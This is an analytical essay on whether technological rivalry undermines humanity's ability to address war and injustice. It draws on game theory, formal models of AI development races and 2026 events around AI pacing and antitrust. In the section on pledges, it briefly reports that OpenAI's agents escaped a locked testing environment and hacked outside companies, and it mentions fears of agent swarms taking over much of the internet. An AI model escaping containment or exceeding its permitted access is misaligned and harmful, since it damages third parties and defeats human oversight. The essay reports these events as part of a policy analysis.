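# Does technological rivalry undermine humanity's ability to solve shared problems such as war and injustice?

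## The argument and the terms it needs

Technological competition is the effort by states or firms to get ahead of rivals in a technology for the power, profit or prestige it brings. Britain and Russia competed over railways near the Afghan border around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons after 1945, and American and Chinese developers now compete over artificial intelligence. A collective problem is a harm that many parties share or cause and that no party can end alone. War, climate change and entrenched injustice are the usual examples. Since the 1940s, scientists and campaigners have argued that technological competition makes such problems harder to solve. The opposite view, that competition supplies much of what a solution needs, is about as old, and some of the same people held parts of both views.

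### Two chains of reasoning

The argument is that human intelligence produces technology, which gives whoever has it an advantage over whoever lacks it. Since the advantage lies in being ahead, rivals compete for it, and each step forward by one side gives the other a reason to try harder. The competition uses up caution, money, attention and trust, all of which people need to solve shared problems. So intelligence that could have gone into ending wars and injustices goes into a contest that leaves people less able to end them.

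The argument depends mostly on the words "uses up", and the four resources run down in different ways. A competition becomes a race when being first seems to bring a large reward. Rivals then value speed itself and become less cautious, because a month spent on testing gives the other side a month's advantage. Money has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use it could have been put to. Attention has one too, because a minister or a physicist who works on missiles this year does not work on something else. Trust declines because competitors keep secrets, and each takes the other's secrecy as a bad sign.

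The opposing argument is that the same rivalry can help solve shared problems. Rivals build tools that other people later put to peaceful uses. To compete with an enemy, governments approve budgets they would never approve for the general good. A danger that rivals have created, such as nuclear war, can also give both sides a new reason to talk.

Both chains can hold at once. A scientist's working week is more or less fixed, so hours spent on a weapon are taken from other work, but a frightened parliament can double a national research budget. Competition could raise or lower trust. The disagreement is therefore mostly about amounts, and about whether competition draws on a fixed stock of each resource or enlarges it.

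### Where the argument comes from

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was early to link competition to distrust. He had worked with the American-British atomic project during the Second World War, and in July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt about what would follow. Bohr (1950) published long passages of it in *Open Letter to the United Nations*. He recalled that fear of being left behind had led various countries to explore the military use of atomic energy in secret. In the memorandum he warned that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". By 1950, he wrote, secrecy in atomic physics had split the world's scientists into camps, barriers to information had fed suspicion, and the United Nations talks on controlling atomic weapons had made no progress.

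Yet Bohr thought the bomb was also an opportunity. He argued that nations could control it only by opening their laboratories and industries to one another, and he expected that openness to build confidence for settling other quarrels. The side in the lead had to make the offer early, because once preparations for a contest were far advanced, he wrote, the same offer would look like coercion. In his letter, then, the bomb could lead to either distrust or cooperation, depending on when the offer came. Washington did not take up his proposal of full mutual openness, so his hope that it would build confidence remains untested. Bohr also recognized that the victors of 1945 already disagreed deeply about politics, so some of the distrust would have arisen without the bomb.

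In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, written after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other signatories were less hopeful about control. They observed that many people hoped to keep war but prohibit modern weapons, and they called this hope illusory. Once war broke out, both sides would start manufacturing hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that built them alone would win. Political scientists now call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself now to a promise it will later have reason to break. Russell and Einstein still welcomed a ban as a first step, since it would lessen the fear of sudden attack. But they held that only renouncing war would remove the danger, and that this would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

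Martin Luther King Jr., the American civil rights leader, extended the argument from war to injustice. In his Nobel lecture, *The quest for peace and justice*, King (1964) treated racial injustice, poverty and war as bound together and traced all three to a moral "lag" behind science, which puts the fault in human motives more than in rivalry. He also said that the most developed nations were devoting their best brains to military technology, which kept that talent from other work, but he gave no figures. This claim is in tension with his statement on poverty that the world already had the resources and the know-how, and that "the deficit is in human will". If that is right, money and talent freed from an arms race would not by themselves reduce poverty. King wanted to turn the arms race into a "peace race", in which nations would still compete, but to bring about peace and prosperity.

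Half a century later, in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) argued that the lag had come to matter more. He described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. (This is a metaphor, not a race in the sense defined above, because the contestants are two quantities.) People have mostly acquired such wisdom from their mistakes. They had fire before fire extinguishers and cars before seat belts, and the delay was tolerable. With nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or very capable AI, the first serious mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it. To explain why wisdom lags, Tegmark borrowed the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn's view that incentives have driven humanity into a bad Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own choice.

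The argument is still made. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the statement accompanying the yearly setting of its Doomsday Clock, blamed "winner-takes-all great power competition" for undermining cooperation on nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. It also blamed complacent leaders and the spread of nationalistic autocracy, but did not estimate how much of the damage each caused.

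### Two games and a dilemma

The standard model of Tallinn's bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research body that studied military strategy. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners tempted to confess. Here the players are two states, A and B, each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each pair of numbers gives A's ranking of an outcome, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

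| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A does better to build in either case, and B can reason the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. They end up here even though neither has misunderstood anything, and neither needs to know what the other wants.

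The trust game, also known as the stag hunt, looks very similar. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Jervis (1978) applied the story to armaments in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, with the stag standing for disarmament.

| Trust game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
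| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3s and 4s have changed places. Each state now prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and will hold back if it expects the other to. The danger is that it may not expect this. A hunter might doubt another's self-control, or suspect that someone else doubts it. Jervis pointed out that voicing this suspicion makes everyone more likely to abandon the hunt.

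The two games need different remedies. In the trust game, it may be enough to have verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state would build even if it knew for certain that its rival would not, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for building. Repetition also helps, because a side that expects to meet the other again can lose future cooperation by cheating now. Jervis treated a dilemma that repeats indefinitely much as he treated the stag hunt.

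It can be hard to tell which game a real rivalry is. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain gained a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain had wasted its money. If only Russia built, Britain was much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured the railway. It never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The omission also makes it hard to tell which game Britain was in. If Britain preferred having no railways to being the only one to build, it was in a trust game, and talking to St Petersburg might have saved both treasuries the expense. If it preferred to build alone, talking would have achieved little.

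Much also depends on how bad the worst outcome (ranked 1) is. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Jervis argued that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other does, and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign.

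Unlike Rousseau's hunters, states also face the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. An arms race occurs when each side increases its weapons partly in response to the other. Jervis argued that even states content with things as they are can end up in one.

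With many players, the same structure is called the public good problem. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. A stable climate is an example. Each country benefits from the emission cuts that others make but pays for its own, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Technological competition can make this problem worse, because a country that cuts emissions while its rivals do not may also fall behind them.

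### Why war and injustice are different problems

War and injustice are different kinds of problems, though people often name them together, as King did. Competition may affect them differently.

War destroys things, so the two sides together end up with less than they started with. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows what follows from this with an example. Two states are dividing $100. If either chooses to fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $50 minus the $20 cost, or $30, to each state. Any division that gives each state more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than war.

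Unequal strength does not change the conclusion. Suppose A would win three times in four. War is now worth $55 to A and $5 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A more than $55 and less than $95. A gets a better bargain, but the range of possible bargains is still $40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. The puzzle appears in an essay from IGCC (2025), the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation: if one side will clearly win, why does the other not capitulate at the outset and spare them both the war?

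Fearon answered that something must stop the two sides from finding the bargain or relying on it. One obstacle is private information. Each side knows its own strength and has reason to exaggerate it. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. The other main obstacle is the commitment problem that worried Russell and Einstein. The example assumes that the sides can divide whatever is in dispute and do not enjoy gambling, but Fearon argued that both conditions usually hold. A larger gap is that his model treats each state as a single person. Leaders who order a war may collect its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, and saving the $20 then gives those leaders no reason to prefer peace. Fearon left this case out of his analysis, though he said he believed it was very important in practice.

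Injustice resembles that omitted case, because somebody benefits from it and an offer that leaves everyone better off may not exist. In *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) described negotiations in which merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, promised Black leaders, among other things, to take down their humiliating racial signs. A few signs came down briefly, and the others stayed up. The campaigners then planned direct action for the Easter season, the busiest shopping period apart from Christmas, when a boycott would hurt the merchants most. King concluded that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily.

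In Fearon's terms, the merchants already held most of the $100 and lost nothing by keeping it. A boycott meant they lost money under the existing arrangement, which created a range of possible bargains where there had been none. King made a similar point when he said that the purpose of direct action was to force a community that had refused to negotiate to do so. Ending an injustice therefore takes a shift of power in addition to the coordination needed to end a war.

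King is also the best source for an objection to drawing the line so sharply. In his Nobel lecture he argued that the agony of the poor diminishes the rich, and said that his movement sought no victory over anyone. If oppressors also lose by oppression, ending it might benefit everybody. That may be true in the long run, but the merchants of Birmingham did not act as if they believed it, and people who must give something up first usually need to be pressed, even when their grandchildren will be glad of the change.

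Martin Luther King Jr. distinguished a "negative peace", the absence of tension, from a "positive peace", the presence of justice. Two empires that stop competing may achieve a negative peace while keeping all their colonies. Evidence that less rivalry leads to fewer wars therefore doesn't show that it also leads to less injustice.

### What "undermine" can mean

The claim that competition undermines humanity's ability to solve its problems can mean at least three things, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

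"Undermine" can mean that the ability falls outright, so that people can no longer do something about a problem when they once could. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made this sort of claim in January 2026, when New START, the last major treaty limiting the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy, was about to expire and end nearly sixty years of efforts to constrain them. Evidence for a fall compares the same thing at two dates, such as the treaties in force, the inspections carried out or the money spent on disease control. This is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, but it does not show what caused the fall, since a treaty can lapse for reasons that have little to do with technology.

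The ability may also be growing, but more slowly than the problems. King's lag and Tegmark's wisdom race are both claims about relative speed, so a record number of treaties and safety researchers would not refute them. Tegmark himself thought that wisdom had gained momentum in 2015. Testing such a claim requires two rates on a common scale, but wisdom has no unit. The best substitute may be delay, such as the years between the first use of a weapon and the first rule that restrains it. Even then, a widening gap might come from the pace of discovery, which could outpace institutions even without rivalry.

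The remaining possibility is that humanity's ability to solve shared problems is lower than it would be with less competition. The payoff tables illustrate this claim, since both sides get 2 where they could have had 3 or 4. The claim can be true even if the ability is steadily improving, and it is the only reading that by definition makes competition the cause. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the world with less competition. Researchers have to rely on formal models, experiments that vary the degree of rivalry, and comparisons between periods or fields with stronger and weaker rivalry.

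Such comparisons depend on what would have happened without competition. The alternative to building in the tables is mutual restraint, which saves resources and preserves trust. Historically, the money for a weapons laboratory might instead have gone to a hospital, or to a tax cut, with no laboratory of any kind being built.

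## How a race leads rivals to neglect safety and rules

Competition may use up four resources, and the theory is most developed for caution. It is easy to see why racers would test less, but harder to say how much less, or why a team keeps going when a disaster would hurt it along with everyone else. Researchers have built formal models to address these questions, and the models can be checked against the conduct of AI companies in 2026.

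### A race run once

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and the losers' precautions make no difference. If the winner's AI does not work as intended, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

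A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads in capability by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − d. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes when

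s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the leader loses the race if it sets its safety above d/e, and it has no reason to go lower. Its safety is d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could overtake by dropping to a safety of 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. In the top row, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster without misjudging anything, because if it were more careful, it would lose to a rival that was less careful still. Until safety reaches its maximum, it depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so halving the lead lowers safety as much as doubling the enmity.

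Nobody refuses to race because waiting offers too little benefit. Investors who face a risky and irreversible choice usually gain by waiting, because they may learn something in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that this reasoning fails when a team would lose a lot by coming second and a disaster would harm winner and loser alike. A team that waits avoids its own mistakes but remains exposed to its rival's.

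Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over many possible leads. They drew each team's capability at random from a range, where a wide range means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. With a range twice as wide as the safety scale and e = 1, their formulas give a 42% risk of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 67% for five. For two teams, the risk falls to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows neither capability can't tell when its rival is just within reach, so cutting safety only modestly improves its odds of winning.

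### A race that goes on

The teams in that model choose once and never respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

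Each firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both advance at full speed.

Now take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. They can both race at full speed, or they can both pace, which here means advancing at speed g so that safety keeps up. If they race, their profits grow at α − β but face the hazard. If they pace, profits grow at only g(α − β) and there is no hazard. With a discount rate r, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

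- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) under joint pacing,
- 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) under joint racing.

The true hazard may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety, so λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Comparing the two expressions shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, this cutoff is 0.02. Profits then grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing, and the faster growth compensates the firms for a hazard of up to 2% a year. With a discount rate of 6%, a dollar of current annual profit is worth $25 under pacing. Under racing, it is worth about $33 if the hazard is 1% and about $17 if it is 4%.

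The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps advancing, so it loses more than it would if both slowed. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the second cutoff is 5% a year, and the stable outcomes are as follows.

| Effective hazard per year | Which is stable? |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Only pacing |

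The middle row shows a trust game, in which each firm will race if it expects the other to. Above 5%, a leader gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh add that if safety research starts far behind, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

Pacing is stable only if it is worth more than racing and neither firm can gain by cheating. A firm that speeds up while its rival is pacing gains a lead as well as faster growth. If the rival notices at once and starts racing too, the cheater gets no lead and does no better than if both had raced. In that case, pacing holds whenever it is worth at least as much as racing. But AI companies usually have their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. If the rival notices only after a lag L, the cheater has built a lead of L(1 − g).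 The rival can never close it, since neither firm can go faster than full speed.

The tolerable lag depends strongly on the hazard. On the figures above, a hazard of exactly 2% allows no lag. At 2.1%, pacing can last with a lag of up to about ten months, and at 3%, up to about nine years. So firms that only slightly prefer pacing need to see what is happening in each other's laboratories almost immediately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, racing lengthens the lag, which makes the race harder to stop.

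Information about rivals raises the risk in Armstrong's model and lowers it in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams cannot retaliate, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by racing, so the prospect of being caught deters them from cheating. Publishing every laboratory's capabilities might therefore help when rivals have agreed to limit their pace and do harm when they have not.

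### When states might pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied similar reasoning to states seeking superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two of the authors work partly at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

The model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be more than 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than defeat. These values and the size of the lead determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.

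| World | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the front-runner does |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

If states are evenly matched, the contest is winner-takes-all (W = 1) and "technological uncertainty" is low, the model puts them in Preemption when C is below about 1.6 and in Trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, they pause without needing to trust each other. If the front-runner instead has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome once C passes about 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, however, the states are in Subversion, where the front-runner's lead lets it be cautious and the laggard takes advantage.

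The assumed 15% risk rests on surveys of AI researchers, but the conclusion depends on it less than one might expect. In the formulas, a state that gives up less safety also gains less speed. Even with a 1% risk, evenly matched states stop preferring to race once C passes 3.8. Anyone who believes catastrophe could mean human extinction will probably put C higher than that.

Roussel and colleagues overreach when they present the model as an argument for a moratorium. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, one of them is certain to end up with a safe superintelligence. This is closer to careful development than to a ban. They also assume that a pause always solves the safety problem. The paper describes uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas this only makes it less clear which state wins, because one of them always does.

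### What the models leave out

The inputs to all three models are mostly illustrative. Enmity has no unit of measurement, and the 2% cutoff above assumes that racing makes profits grow by 4% a year. AI investors hope for much faster growth. If the figure were 20%, firms would find racing worthwhile up to a hazard of 10% a year, which few people outside the firms would accept. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and the economists note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the rest of society's losses.

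Safety may help a company compete as well as slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company, Anthropic, had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". A company that causes a disaster or an embarrassment may lose customers, which gives it a reason for caution that Armstrong's teams lack. The strength of this reason will depend on whether customers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one before something goes wrong.

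Another doubtful assumption is that the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that racing slows this rise. Much safety research involves studying or working with existing AI systems. If companies replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long with each and have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. That would make pacing more valuable than the formula implies. But a firm that paused too early would also hold safety research back. Amodei thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the relevant dangers. He compared studying them in order to align later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

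The parties may also disagree about how large the hazard is. If one firm estimates it at 1% a year and the other at 10%, the first will race even if the second would much prefer to go slower. None of the three models includes such a disagreement, though Roussel and colleagues list it among the features to add.

Rivalry is only one of three parts of a firm's incentive to race, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The firm also discounts the future and ignores the harm that a disaster would do to others, and both of these would remain if there were a single developer. Fudenberg and Koh's formula even allows a monopolist to be less cautious than rivals. With a constant hazard, a firm without a rival keeps the whole of α, so on the figures above it would race at any hazard below 5% a year. Two rivals could agree to slow down at 3%, because part of what each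 gains by advancing comes at the other's expense, so they lose less by slowing down together. But a real monopolist might gain less than this from improving a product that its customers cannot abandon. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model the *Prizes* paper summarizes, also found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Even so, the dangers of racing are not enough to justify a monopoly.

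### Pledges and calls for pacing

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company loosening a safety commitment and naming its competitors as the reason. In its original policy of September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

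This is very close to Armstrong's reasoning, in which the loser's precautions are worthless. It also resembles a trust game in which cooperation failed. Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that this had not happened. However, the company stood to profit from continuing regardless of what its competitors did, so its explanation does not establish whether it acted because of them or for profit. Dropping the promise also does not show that Anthropic reduced its precautions. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

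Within months the company was asking for a collective version of what it had abandoned. In June 2026, when Claude was writing about 80% of its code, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor. In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement initially had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and senior scientists from rival companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By September it had 1,386.

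The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a textbook case of the prisoner's dilemma. The statement fits a trust game equally well. A company gives up little by signing it, so its signature doesn't show whether it would slow down if it were certain that the others had.

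Competition does not rule out every unilateral pause, even one that sets a company back. OpenAI paused its own model training after the July breach, Axios reported. But the pause was a response to one company's accident, not a lasting slowdown. Axios also described pressures that have little to do with rivals. About 40% of the American stock market had become tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would hurt many shareholders even if every laboratory agreed to it.

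On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his plan. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that he feared a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. After that, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

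Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, and that OpenAI promised to match the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh see such evaluators as a way to help rivals notice cheating sooner. If their model is right, this step is more useful than any number of signatures, although it only makes restraint visible and doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

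### The antitrust dispute

Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, because an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks very much like a cartel. He asked the American government for a narrow waiver to let the companies hold safety talks. Constantin noted that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence is largely public. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed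 it the same day. The court must decide whether public endorsements amount to an agreement.

The plaintiffs argue that the law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", though they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The companies say the reverse, and the models imply it too when the hazard is moderate, because a firm that slows alone then mostly gives up its position. But economics also supports the plaintiffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing holds because both firms would race forever if either one cheated, and economists explain price-fixing with the same kind of threat. The model also counts only the firms' profits, so it does not show whether customers would be better off with safer AI that arrives later.

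A government could avoid the conflict by setting the pace itself, so that the companies need no agreement among themselves. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Some critics distrust the companies' motives more than their method. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race increases the risks, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could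 mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing helps the follower, because the leader waits at the threshold while the follower catches up. But the model has only two firms, so it can't show whether pacing would shut out newcomers. In practice, the effect would depend largely on the rule. A ceiling on the most advanced systems binds only the companies that have reached it, so smaller ones could keep closing the gap. Expensive audits for every developer would burden small companies more, and a limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep companies in their current order. Critics who say pacing protects the leaders can find some support in Amodei's essay, which says that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company can be right about a risk and still propose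 the remedy that suits it best, which is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules.

### Race talk and regulation

A race can lead governments to weaken safety rules, as well as companies to weaken their own precautions. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and be secure. If every country acts on this belief, each removes its safeguards for fear of the others, and all become less safe.

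Abiri, a law professor, did not dispute that countries compete over AI, but argued that deregulation fails to deliver what its supporters promise, for three reasons. A lead in AI does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Rules need not slow innovation much, because clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Fewer safeguards make a country less secure, because it becomes easier to spread disinformation, build biological weapons or deploy systems that nobody can control.

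If a lead disappears within months, winning is worth less, which makes a pause easier to sustain in Roussel's model. But a shrinking lead also brings the racers closer together, and in Armstrong's model that is when the leader is least careful. To offset a fall in the lead from 9 to 2, enmity would have to fall by the same factor of four and a half. So although Abiri's figure is good evidence that deregulation gains little, it gives little reason to expect that governments will stop wanting it.

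Abiri documented the rhetoric about an AI race well. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine who won a global competition. It is harder to show that this rhetoric changed policy. Companies also dislike regulation in industries where nobody mentions China, and Abiri thought the idea of a race survived because it served powerful interests. Some people may cite the race to justify positions they hold for other reasons.

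The race argument has had mixed results so far. The moratorium never became law. California, New York and the European Union have all passed rules for frontier AI, and GovAI notes that they built partly on the companies' own voluntary frameworks, so a pledge can influence the law even after the company that made it backs away. The race argument has had more success at the federal level. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*,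 2026).

Talk of a race can also help those who want rules. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI began with the laboratories' race to build ever more powerful systems. They said this race had made protecting the public more urgent.

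## Whether races take money, talent and attention from shared problems

On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched, Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor families and some mule-drawn wagons to the launch site in Florida. Abernathy had succeeded Martin Luther King Jr. as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, came out to meet him and later dictated a memo about the meeting. *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch* (Bartels, 2019) quotes the memo at length. Abernathy said he was proud of Apollo, but that a fifth of Americans could not afford basic needs such as food, clothing or housing. Paine replied that if NASA could solve poverty in the United States by not pushing the launch button, "then we would not push that button". He called the agency's advances "child's play" compared with the human problems that concerned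 Abernathy, and hoped Abernathy would "hitch his wagons to our rocket" by using Apollo to spur the country on.

Abernathy's complaint depends on three claims. The first is that resources were limited, so a moon rocket left less for everything else. The second is that Congress could and would have spent the money on the poor instead. The third is that this spending would have reduced poverty. Paine disputed only the third claim.

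Apollo cost about $25 billion, and in 1969 about 24 million Americans were poor. Divided among them over ten years, the money would have come to roughly $100 a year each, or $400 for a family of four, when the poverty line for such a family was about $3,700. Poor families would have noticed the difference, but most would still have been poor.

Congress probably would not have moved the money to social programs. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* cites a NASA historian's finding that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost. Congress paid for it anyway, largely because of the Soviet Union. In a taped meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space and that the reason to spend so much was to beat the Soviets. Without the rivalry, Congress might never have appropriated most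 of the $25 billion for anything. Sylvia Drew Ivie, a civil rights lawyer who criticized Apollo in 1969, told the magazine fifty years later that the country had enough money for both Apollo and social programs but lacked the desire to do both. King had said much the same about poverty in general.

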